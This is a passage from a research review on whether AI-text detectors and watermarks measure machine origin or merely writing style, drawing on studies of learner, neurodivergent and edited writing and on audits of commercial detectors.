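| Binoculars | 0.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.33 |

People wrote all these texts, so a score that measured only origin would be at 0.5 in every case. The scores without a baseline treat formal writers as more machine-like, while Fast-DetectGPT does the reverse. Smirnov explains this with the likelihood ratio:

evidence of machine origin = p(text | machine) / p(text | human)

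A machine may be likely to write a given formal sentence, but a person who writes formally may be just as likely to write it. The ratio of the two probabilities, with the machine's on top, is then 1, and the sentence is no evidence either way. Raw predictability approximates only the numerator, so a detector that relies on it treats the sentence as evidence of a machine. The baselines in Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT partly substitute for the denominator. If they overcorrect, informal text will look more machine-like.

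Trained classifiers can have the same weakness as raw predictability. Smirnov trained a classifier based on the ELECTRA model and set its threshold to catch 90% of machine text. It flagged 8% of formal essays by native speakers and 7% of scientific texts, but only about 0.1% of learners' texts, transcribed African American speech and mixed Hindi and English. Smirnov concludes that such detectors are biased against formal prose rather than non-standard English. The evidence supports that conclusion for this classifier, although the groups again produced different kinds of text. BAID's results for Desklib and E5 show that other classifiers can behave very differently on dialect.

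Detectors can disagree about whether a change makes text look more or less machine-like, even when no human groups are involved. Kirichenko had the same models write Russian texts on the same tasks under different instructions, ranging from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid typical features of machine writing. Changing the instructions lowered the machine-likeness scores from three methods and raised the score from a language model acting as judge, and all four changes were statistically significant. The methods responded to different parts of the change in instructions.

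Differences in writing conditions may also explain some apparent group effects. Stowe and colleagues used persuasive school essays by students of similar ages, which reduces this problem, but the students didn't all answer the same question under the same conditions.

### Neurodivergent writers

Autistic students and academics have described false accusations of AI use, and some attribute them to a formal or formulaic style. The only sizeable test so far is Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026). They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They then ran OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text on the posts.

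The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% from the general ones. When Chambers and Kelley cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Posts from the autism forums had 1.5 times the odds of a high machine score in a regression that held perplexity, word length, sentence length and date constant. The effect is statistically significant, but it would fall just inside the negligible range on the ETS scale.

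Predictable wording doesn't explain the difference, because average perplexity was about the same in both sets of posts and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. Research describes autistic language as sometimes repetitive and sometimes unusual in word choice, traits that would affect predictability in opposite ways.

The study can't establish how often detectors wrongly flag autistic people. Nobody verified who was autistic, and both sets of posts probably include autistic and non-autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing makes the true gap look smaller. But they also removed posts that mentioned autism from the general set, so the two sets differ in topic too, and the detector may have responded to that. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release and could be machine-written. The results come from one detector, several years older than the tools schools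 now use.

BAID includes students' disability status, but this category isn't limited to neurodivergence. Desklib flagged 19% of essays by students with a disability and 16% of essays by other students. ZipPy flagged fewer essays by students with a disability (74%) than by other students (85%).

In a 2024 report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a Turnitin executive says the company deliberately includes extra writing by underrepresented groups in its data. According to the same report, Turnitin doesn't train specifically on writing by neurodivergent students and has no access to the medical histories it would need to identify them.

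As of early December 2026, no sound data appear to exist on whether current detectors flag neurodivergent writers more often than others. A convincing study would give the same writing tasks to people with and without a confirmed diagnosis. It would need nearly 8,000 texts from each group to reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 1.5% from one of 1%.

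## Changing the style while the origin stays the same

Groups of writers usually differ in age, task and topic as well as in style, so comparing their false positive rates can't fully show what a detector responds to. A more direct test changes the wording of a text but not who or what wrote it. If the score changes, the detector is responding to something other than origin. Two studies from 2026 ran such tests, one on human texts and one on machine texts. Scores changed in both, but in different directions for different detectors.

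### Why paired texts are stronger evidence

Suppose a detector gives a learner's essay about smoking a score of 0.40 and a native speaker's essay about sport a score of 0.10. The gap could come from first language, age, topic or length. If an editor then corrects the learner's essay and its score falls to 0.25, the writer's age and first language can't explain the drop, because they are the same for both versions. Comparing two versions of one document also makes small effects easier to detect, because scores often vary far more between documents than between versions.

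A paired comparison measures the effect of the whole edit. An editor who corrects articles may also shorten sentences and replace words, and the change in score doesn't show which of these mattered.

Editing a human text keeps its origin fixed only if the editor is also human. When ChatGPT reworded essays in the 2023 experiments, a machine chose some of the new words. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) has the same problem. It tested twelve detectors on 14,700 samples of human writing that AI tools had polished to varying degrees. The detectors often flagged even minimally polished texts, but these flags are not clearly errors, because AI had supplied some of the wording. Tang and colleagues measured the effect of increasing amounts of AI editing on 936 human drafts. Their detector, CPD, separated the unedited drafts from fully machine-written texts with an AUROC of 0.94, which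 fell to 0.88 after light AI editing and 0.78 after the heaviest. The editing made the drafts look more like machine text, but it also made them partly machine-written.

### 135,389 documents before and after human editing

Park and colleagues used the records of Wordvice, a company whose native-speaker editors correct English written by non-native speakers. Academic editing accounts for 53% of the documents and admissions essays for 38%. Of the 135,389 pairs of original and edited texts, 104,752 date from 2018 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The editors could use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation.

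The researchers measured editing as the number of characters the editor deleted and inserted, divided by the length of the original. Replacing one five-letter word with another in a 100-character passage gives 10%. The median was 17.5%. The edits changed the general character of the prose very little. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, average sentence length fell from 24.4 to 23.5 words, and average word length rose from 5.20 to 5.25 letters.

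The table shows how often 13 detectors flagged the documents from 2018 to 2022, before and after editing. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this period, so both appear here. The effect size is the average change in score across all years, in standard deviations. A plus sign means editing made the texts look more machine-like.

| Detector | Flagged before → after, first set | Flagged before → after, second set | Effect size |
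| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood, log-rank, entropy, GLTR | about 100% → about 100% | about 100% → about 100% | +0.16 to +0.40 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% → 31.6% | 24.7% → 30.1% | +0.18 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% → 27.3% | 19.5% → 26.4% | +0.24 |
| LRR | 0.2% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.2% | +0.16 |
| DivEye | 0.4% → 0.6% | 2.1% → 0.9% | +0.15 |
| BiScope | 0.6% → 0.3% | 1.9% → 1.3% | −0.45 |
| Binoculars | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% | +0.05 |
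| RoBERTa (GPT-2 detector) | 93.1% → 93.9% | 92.7% → 94.4% | +0.09 |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% → 7.6% | 21.9% → 8.9% | −0.31 |
| RADAR | 88.3% → 86.4% | 75.8% → 70.1% | −0.24 |

In both sets, the same human edits made MAGE and RADAR less likely to flag a text and Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to. The sets differ in the size of the changes for MAGE and RADAR, and in the direction of the change for DivEye. An author who paid for editing would have roughly halved the risk of a false flag from MAGE and raised the risk from Fast-DetectGPT by about a quarter.

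Seven of the 13 effect sizes reach 0.2, the conventional minimum for a small effect, and Park and colleagues treat these as practically significant. But effect size is a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. Entropy has one of the largest effects, yet it flagged nearly every document both before and after editing. Of the seven, only LastDE+, MAGE and RADAR had false positive rates that changed by more than one percentage point. Fast-DetectGPT's effect size is just under 0.2, but its false positive rate rose by 4.6 points over all years.

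### How the cut-offs produced rates from 0% to 100%

The false positive rates range from 0% to 100% on the same human documents, but this range says little about how the detectors perform in normal use. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For ten of the 13 detectors, they used a formula or left the raw statistic as it was, and the formulas determine where the cut-off falls. The one for log-likelihood is:

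score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (average log-probability + 5)))

This exceeds 0.5 whenever the average surprisal is below 5, a perplexity of about 148. Human texts in the RAID benchmark had average perplexities of about 9 and 21 with two different scoring models, so a cut-off of 148 would flag almost any competent English prose, whoever wrote it.

A low Binoculars ratio is supposed to indicate machine text, but the formula listed for the Binoculars result rises with the ratio. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, the scale is reversed and the near-zero false positive rate is meaningless. The version of DivEye also differs from the original, using only the variance of surprisal instead of a classifier trained on nine features.

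The changes in false positive rates are more informative than the rates themselves, but they also depend on the threshold. If editing raises a document's score from 0.45 to 0.55, it creates a false positive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Park and colleagues are wrong that using the same threshold for both versions of a document removes this dependence. The average changes in score don't depend on the threshold.

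### Why the same edits have opposite effects

For detectors based on word statistics, the likely reason is that corrected English is easier to predict. Editing lowered average surprisal from about 3.0 to 2.9, as calculated from the average log-likelihood scores. This fits Al Ali and colleagues' explanation for Czech, that learners' errors made their essays harder to predict. In the 2023 experiment, however, more native-like vocabulary raised perplexity. Making a learner's English more native-like can therefore raise or lower perplexity, depending on whether the editor mainly replaces common words or corrects errors.

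It is less clear why MAGE and RADAR moved the other way. Both were trained on labelled examples, and the human examples may have contained few learner errors, so edited documents would resemble them more closely. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the older RoBERTa detector's scores rose slightly even though it is also a trained classifier.

If editing causes the changes, more editing should produce larger ones. Park and colleagues divided the documents into fifths by the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most-edited fifth, and the drop grew steadily across the fifths in between. Among the 57,207 documents with more than 20% editing, MAGE's false positive rate fell from 25.3% to 9.4%.

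The pattern is less convincing for other detectors. LastDE+'s score rose by 0.027 in the least-edited fifth and by only 0.037 in the most-edited. Binoculars' score rose by 0.028 in the least-edited fifth and fell by at most 0.004 in the others. Light editing is unlikely to have several times the effect of heavy editing, so something else probably contributed, perhaps differences in how the two versions were stored or converted to plain text. Reformatting alone can change a detector's verdict, as the tests with rewrapped lines showed.

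The amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in score changes, so it is a poor predictor of what will happen to an individual document's score. This figure doesn't measure how much of a detector's score depends on style, because two editors can change the same number of characters in very different ways, one by correcting verb endings and the other by restructuring sentences. RoBERTa's score fell by 0.004 when the edits were grammatical corrections and rose by 0.011 when they were changes of vocabulary.

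The study doesn't cover commercial detectors, so it doesn't show whether Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin would respond to human editing. It also doesn't include machine texts edited in the same way. One of its three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text, although the results don't consistently favour editing.

### Smaller effects after ChatGPT's release

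Editing had much less effect on the scores of documents from 2023 to 2025. It lowered MAGE's average score by 0.130 for documents from before 2023, but by only 0.031 for the later ones. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's average score by 0.038 for the earlier documents and 0.013 for the later ones. The number of detectors with an effect size of at least 0.2 fell from eight to two.

Park and colleagues suggest that recent writing is already closer to the polished language that detectors associate with AI. Writers may, for example, have run their drafts through a chatbot or grammar checker before sending them to Wordvice, leaving the editor less to correct. The entropy scores fit this account. Unedited documents scored 0.03 higher after 2022 than before, more than the 0.017 that editing added in the earlier period.

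MAGE's results fit less well. It flagged 21.9% of unedited documents in the earlier period and 10.1% in the later one, although the later documents are more likely to contain machine-written text. This drop also explains part of the smaller effect of editing, since there were fewer flags for editing to remove. Changes in the company's customers, the kinds of document or the editors' working methods could also have contributed.

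The later documents are weaker evidence about false positives because nobody knows how many were written without AI. A flag on a draft from 2024 could be correct. The change between the two versions is still informative if the editors followed the rule against AI rewriting.

### Human edits to machine text

In *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), experienced editors revised 2,187 texts from ten open models, correcting facts and improving style and fluency. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o also edited the same texts. The table shows how well three detectors separated each version from human answers to the same prompts.

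| Detector (AUROC) | Unedited machine text | Edited by people | Edited by Llama 3.1 | Edited by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Log-likelihood (Falcon-7B) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Human editing made machine text harder for Binoculars to recognise, while editing by another model had much less effect. Llama changed about 80% of the text on average and the human editors about 70%, so the amount of editing doesn't explain the difference. Binoculars therefore seems to respond partly to who chose the words, or at least to differences between human and model editing styles. But MAGE shows almost no difference between human and GPT-4o edits.

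However, the editors changed 70% of the text, so the edited versions are no longer clearly machine-written. Much of the drop in AUROC could come from detectors correctly responding to human wording. The guidelines specified changes of 20% to 40%, but the editors found that rewriting whole sections often worked better.

### Asking a model for a different style

Researchers can avoid mixed authorship by changing a model's instructions instead of editing its output. The model then writes every word of both versions.

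Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *How You Prompt Matters!*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write essays on the same 500 questions using a basic instruction and eleven variants. Each variant added one ordinary requirement, such as "Your essay must be persuasive to readers", and none mentioned detection. The human essays stayed the same, so any change in a detector's F1 had to come from the machine essays.

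The ArguGPT detector's F1 on GPT-4 essays had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the twelve instructions. The standard deviation was 2.4 points across twelve paraphrases of the basic instruction and 1.1 points across twelve essays generated from one instruction. Requests for professional-level vocabulary or for diverse words and sentence structures had the largest effects. Most of the requirements made the essays harder to detect, by up to 40 points.

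Davinci-002, an older model, serves as a control because it followed the requirements only about half the time. F1 for its essays varied little (standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.4), so the requirements seem to have affected detection through the wording they produced. Detectors don't all depend on style to the same extent, since a detection method that gave ChatGPT ten labelled essays for comparison was much more stable, with standard deviations of about 1.2 for essays by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

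### Three briefs for the same Russian texts

Kirichenko applied the same idea to newer models and compared four ways of scoring machine-likeness. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, including analytical articles and pages meant to rank well in search engines. Each model did every task twice under each of three briefs, giving 1,079 texts (one is missing). The first brief was neutral, the second set strict editorial rules, and the third asked the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. The collection also has 803 human texts from before 2022, but the comparison of briefs uses only the machine texts.

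The four methods are a style index with weights set in advance, a trained classifier, average surprisal under a Russian language model, and a language model that judges each text. The table shows the average change from the neutral brief. Higher values mean more machine-like text, except for surprisal, where higher values mean less machine-like text.

| Method | Strict editorial brief | Brief to avoid machine features |
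| --- | --- | --- |
| Style index (0–100) | +3.28 | −1.77 |
| Trained classifier (0–1) | +0.052 | −0.094 |
| Average surprisal | +0.013 (not significant) | +0.114 |
| Judge model (0–100) | +0.51 (not significant after correction) | +0.52 |

Under the third brief, only the judge rated the texts as more machine-like. Kirichenko concludes that the methods don't measure one common quantity.

The details support this conclusion, though the judge's scores are not the main evidence. The judge gave 86% of texts one of two scores, and its scores for the same text differed by almost 5 points on average between runs. A half-point change may be statistically significant over 359 pairs of texts, but we can infer almost nothing from it about an individual text.

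The style index provides better evidence because its result splits exactly into formatting and prose. Under the third brief, changes in formatting lowered the index by 3.44 points, while changes in the prose raised it by 1.67. The request to avoid machine features therefore made the prose look more machine-like by this measure, and the total fell only because the formatting changed. The classifier's drop also disappeared without formatting features. Average surprisal, which doesn't count headings or lists, still rose by 0.114, an increase in perplexity of about 12%.

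The classifier's figures cover only the 15 search-engine tasks, while the other three cover all 45. Kirichenko owns the tool behind the style index, but published the finding that the index reverses direction without formatting.

### When the source predicts the class

The classifier separated human from machine texts almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.997. This doesn't show that it detects origin, because the name of the source alone predicted the class even better. The rule based on the source ranked the two classes perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it typically flagged every human text from a new source, because the threshold did not carry over to that source.

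One of the classifier's cues for human writing was slight repetition, which it learned from a fault in data collection. Some human texts contained repeated sentences, mostly because of errors in extracting them from web pages, but none of the machine texts did. Kirichenko lengthened 60 test documents by duplicating sentences and scored each with several versions of the classifier. Of the 464 verdicts, 109 changed, all to "human".

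In another test, a program removed the markers for bold type from a text by Nemotron. The software that prepares texts for the detector extracted the same full text before and after, at 14,485 characters. But it had treated bold lines as headings, and without the markers it counted them as ordinary prose. All six versions of the classifier that applied to this text changed their verdict, with machine probabilities falling from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. This case is extreme, as changes of this kind reversed an average of 2.3% of verdicts across the 60 documents. Still, it shows that the preparation software can decide the result, even with every word unchanged.

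Kirichenko tested the classifier on 18 splits of the data, withholding certain sources, genres or models from training in each. The false positive rates varied widely between splits.

| Human texts | Median false positive rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.8% | 2.6–31.0% |
| Formal scientific prose (167 texts) | 6.6% | 4.2–52.1% |
| Translations (73 texts) | 3.4% | 1.4–12.3% |

Formal scientific prose had a higher false-flag rate than human texts overall, but translations did not. The highest rates came from a version of the detector whose training data excluded texts written for search engines. We can't tell from these figures whether formality itself causes false flags, because the formal group consists of all the scientific papers and nothing else, so the effects of register and genre can't be separated. All the translations come from one source.

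### A design that crosses origin with style

Each study above either changes the style of only human text or only machine text, or changes the origin of the wording along with the style. A full design would test both human and machine text in each of two styles. The invented scores below show why all four combinations are necessary.

| Text | Detector C | Detector D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, plain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
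| Human, formal | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Machine, plain | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Machine, formal | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A test collection with only plain human texts and formal machine texts would show a gap of 0.80 for both detectors, so they would appear equally good. With all four combinations, the effects separate:

effect of origin = average machine score − average human score

effect of style = average formal score − average plain score

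For Detector C, the effect of origin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and the effect of style is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. For Detector D, origin has no effect and style has an effect of 0.80. Origin and style also interact in Detector C, because formality adds 0.40 to a machine text's score but only 0.20 to a human text's.

The nearest existing collection is HART, from *Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025). It contains equal numbers of four kinds of text, similar in length, that combine human or AI-generated ideas with human or AI-generated wording. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished texts that a model had written from scratch from the other three kinds with an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 when it had to detect AI-generated ideas regardless of wording, a task on which perplexity alone did slightly worse than guessing (0.47). But language models did most of the rewording,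 even when the aim was to make AI text look human. HART therefore varies both the origin of the ideas and the way a model has reworded them, so it can't show how style affects detector scores when all the words have the same origin.

In a stronger version, people and models would write on the same tasks, and each would produce a plain and a formal text. No editor would have to change the style, which would avoid the problem of mixed authorship. People would write under supervision, so that the origin of their texts is certain. All the texts would pass through the same software and have the same file format, so that no trace of the source could reveal whether a person or a model wrote them.

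Fluency and register can vary independently, so fluency needs its own comparison. Human editors could correct errors in both human and machine texts without knowing which were which and without changing the register. Since AI assistants make few errors, researchers would first have to ask them for imperfect English or add typical learner errors to both kinds of text. Researchers should also run a control group of texts through the same editing software without changing them, to catch shifts like those in the least-edited Wordvice documents.

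In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 297 people with a computing background to edit either the published abstracts or GPT-4o abstracts of the same 45 papers for a hypothetical conference. They told about half of the participants the source, and disabled copying in the editing software to keep them all from using AI. Average editing in the four groups ranged from 211 to 310 characters per abstract. Running detectors on all the abstracts before and after editing would show whether the same kind of revision changes detector scores for human and machine texts by the same amount. It wouldn't separate the effects of fluency and register, because participants could make any changes they thought would get the abstract accepted.

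## Strong detectors, experienced readers and watermarks as measures of origin

Most of the detectors whose scores changed with editing or prompting were open, and several were weak to begin with. The best commercial detectors almost never flag human writing, and some people who use language models every day are nearly as reliable. Both results suggest that detection can depend on origin rather than style. Watermarks measure origin more directly, because the generator adds a signal to the text that is unrelated to how people write.

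### An audit of four detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres. For each passage, four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length. Jabarian and Imas then ran three commercial detectors and the open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2. The table shows the false positive rates.

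| Genre (human passages) | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novels (1,000) | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| News (300) | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 78% |
| Amazon reviews (200) | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% | 31% |
| Blogs (200) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 65% |
| Résumés (192) | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 69% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% | 52% |

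These rates somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in ordinary use. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that best separated human from AI texts in the set they were testing, which a teacher or editor can't do. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels.

The 78% for RoBERTa is the figure for news in the paper's table, although the text gives the range as 30% to 69%. On news, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, so human articles tended to score as more machine-like than machine ones. No threshold works well with such a ranking, and the selection rule produced one that flags most articles of either kind. The 78% therefore shows that this old detector is useless on newer models, but it is weak evidence about open detectors in general.

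With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, which is closer to normal use, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, while OriginalityAI flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine passages, depending on the generator.

Within a genre, a detector could perhaps get these results by measuring register. Jabarian and Imas say they matched the texts on readability, but their figures show a gap. GPT-4.1's Amazon reviews have an average reading level of grade 13.4, compared with 7.4 for the human reviews, and its blogs, news and restaurant reviews are about four to five grades above the human ones. A rule that flagged reviews that were hard to read would do quite well on reviews. It would fail across genres, because human news averages grade 11.0 and GPT-4.1's blogs only 9.9. A cut-off low enough to catch the typical machine blog would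 flag a lot of human journalism. Pangram handled both genres with one threshold, so it can't simply be measuring reading level.

Jabarian and Imas also put every machine passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords machine text to evade detectors. This changes the style, but a machine still chooses the words. Pangram missed at most 5% of the reworded passages in any genre. GPTZero missed at most 7% before the rewording and between 26% and 77% after it. For these texts, then, Pangram mostly detected machine origin, while GPTZero mostly responded to style. Very short texts were harder, and Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words.

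### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution choosing a detector first decide the highest false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much machine text the detectors miss. The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four generators.

| Detector | Machine text missed, cap of 0.5% | Machine text missed, cap of 1% |
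| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's figure fell from 100% to under 3% because a false positive cap of 1% leaves room for the few human passages it wrongly flags. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it scored those passages near the maximum. It could meet a cap below 0.71% only by flagging nothing.

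The paper also tries a false positive cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test this properly because the cap would allow only a fifth of a false positive. Pangram wrongly flagged one passage at this setting, which is a rate five times the cap. Even its zero false positives at the 0.5 threshold are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

### Pangram's own error rates

Pangram's makers test on far larger collections. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. Utomo (2026), who works for a company that makes AI writing tools, writes in *Pangram 4* that the first figure comes from 41 flags on a million English web texts. The vendor's figures don't quite fit together. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts while flagging 0.0041% of human ones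 must have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on those texts. The reported AUROC was therefore calculated either on different texts or from a different detector output than the one used for the verdicts.

Outside tests support the general size of the false positive rate. The two flags on 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* amount to 0.01%, which is compatible with the vendor's figure but also with a true rate several times as high. In the same comparison, Pangram 4 did not mark a single segment as AI-written or AI-assisted on the pages that an open detector had wrongly flagged, so whatever made those pages look machine-like to the open detector had no visible effect on Pangram's labels.

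*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports rates by genre for the version released two months before Pangram 4. These are also the company's own results.

| Human texts | False positive rate | Number of texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical papers | 0.01% | 65,053 |
| Documentation for Amazon's cloud services | 0.01% | 11,652 |
| Long creative writing | 0.01% | 10,495 |
| Academic writing | 0.02% | 62,971 |
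| Recipes | 0.02% | 22,421 |
| News, several languages | 0.03% | 100,199 |
| Academic writing put through Google Translate | 0.17% | 600 |
| Poetry | 0.49% | 12,769 |

Genre still makes a difference, since the rate for poetry is about 50 times the rate for biomedical papers. But the order is not what a detector of formal or predictable prose would produce. Papers and technical documentation are at the bottom. (The figure for translated writing is a single text, and a machine did choose its English words.)

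The ranking may reflect training data more than register. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) reports false positive rates for an earlier version, with recipes highest at 0.23% and poems at 0.05%. Emi, a co-founder of the company, explains that recipes and poetry are short, often lack complete sentences and are rarer online than other kinds of text. A year later, the rate for recipes had fallen to 0.02% and the rate for poetry had risen, though the comparison is rough because the test sets may also have changed. Formulaic writing apparently remains a weak point, as Masrour and colleagues warn that templated text, instructions and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives.

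*How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.02% on learner writing. Masrour and colleagues report no flags on the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study and list fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3. The 91 essays are now poor evidence because they have been public for years and, as Masrour and colleagues caution, a developer can easily train on a published benchmark. The 0.02% figure is more informative, although it is five times the 0.004% that Emi reported for academic essays a month earlier. If both figures are right and the texts are comparable, learners would receive only about 16 more false flags per 100,000 essays.

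### Readers who know the style

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain why. The majority verdict of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even though some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or humanized. Readers who seldom used such models did little better than guessing, much like the annotators of school essays.

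The five had no special training, so they had presumably learned the style of AI assistants by using them. Their explanations relied heavily on "AI vocabulary", the words that assistants overuse. They also mentioned formality, originality and clarity. Formality is a matter of register, and AI vocabulary largely is too, because many of the words belong to the dense, polished manner of assistants. Clarity is close to fluency, and only originality is about what a text says.

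The readers identified origin well even though they relied mostly on style. The human articles were published journalism, so they were also fluent and often formal, and a reader who labelled every polished article as machine-written would have made dozens of mistakes. The readers must have recognised a more particular combination, in which a formal tone counted against a text only alongside other signs. A feature of register can therefore be good evidence of origin if the judge knows how people write in that register.

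Professional journalists wrote the experiment's human articles, and readers familiar with their prose may misjudge writing by learners or first-year students. Even if readers mislabelled none of the roughly 150 human articles, their true false positive rate could still be 2%. Jabarian and Imas also object that experts can't read as much text as institutions want to check.

### What a near-zero error rate establishes

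If a detector flags almost no human text in a large and varied collection and catches nearly all the machine text, the trait it measures must hardly overlap between the two. Many people write fluent or formal prose, so that trait cannot be fluency or formality alone. This is evidence of validity, and it rules out the simplest complaint against detectors, that they measure only fluency or formality, at least for Pangram on the kinds of text in these tests.

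Some of the tests by Desai and colleagues go further, because they separate origin from things that usually accompany it. In one set of stories, people wrote in their own words from ideas that a model had supplied. Pangram 4.1 judged the prose human 96% of the time, so it was apparently responding to who chose the words and not to the plot. The researchers also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case general-purpose models were passing old texts as human because of their dates. For three leading models, at most four verdicts on either ideas or prose changed, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt again. (An open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was less steady and switched 29 of its verdicts about ideas to AI.)

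The trait could still be the style of current assistants, which few people happen to reproduce in full, rather than machine origin itself. Pangram's low flag rate on base-model text suggests this. So does a test by Epoch AI, in which Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages but missed 10.1% of machine passages that imitated a particular author, counting "mixed" verdicts as misses. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A style distinct enough to identify the developer is also distinct enough to identify a machine, but it is a feature of those companies' current products and can change with the next release.

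The format of a text can also affect detection. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector for mathematical writing, tested Pangram 4 on proofs by leading models, with its threshold reset to flag 0.1% of human texts. Pangram 4 flagged 87.5% of the proofs as LaTeX, the code mathematicians type, but 65.6% as plain text, though the same models had produced the proofs in both cases. Pangram doesn't claim that its detector handles text dominated by notation, so this test is at the edge of the detector's range.

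In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes checking an essay of about 5,000 words that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram labelled the whole essay 100% human and a section of about 300 words, submitted alone, 100% AI, both with high confidence. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled them human, so the label changed even though the words and their origin were the same. Utomo attributes results like this to the way Pangram splits a document into overlapping windows, which lets the surrounding text affect a passage's label. Pangram 4 uses smaller segments, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

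One case can't change an error rate, but an error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among writers. A rate of one in 24,000 could mean that every human text runs the same tiny risk, or that a few writers whose habits resemble an assistant's are flagged repeatedly while everyone else is safe. Utomo quotes a forum comment making this point and notes that Pangram's published statistics can't show which is true. Finding out would require many verified texts from each writer.

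A detector's reported false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram's rate, like GPTZero's, was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag. A test set may also be less independent than it looks. Emi recalls that an early version of Pangram did very well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on articles the staff had collected by hand, because it had learned how one dataset formatted phonetic spellings.

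### How a watermark test works

A watermark avoids much of this because its designers create the link between score and origin. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple version. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a marked half and an unmarked half, then makes the marked tokens somewhat more likely. The division changes from token to token, so a reader sees no pattern. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count how many of a text's tokens fell in the marked half.

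In a text written without the watermark, about half should be. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (m − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens and m is the number on the marked list. For 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. If 135 tokens are marked, z is 35 / 7.07 = 4.95. A text without the watermark would score this high by chance about four times in ten million.

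Someone who doesn't have the key can't favour marked tokens, whether they are drafting a lease, texting a friend or writing an exam essay in their third language. Each token they choose has a one-in-two chance of being marked. For human texts, the score therefore has the same distribution in every group, as measurement invariance requires. Researchers have to test Pangram for this on each kind of writing, but for a watermark it follows from the random key. The institution can also set the false positive rate in advance. For example, a threshold of 4 gives about three false flags per 100,000 texts.

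### Where the guarantee breaks down

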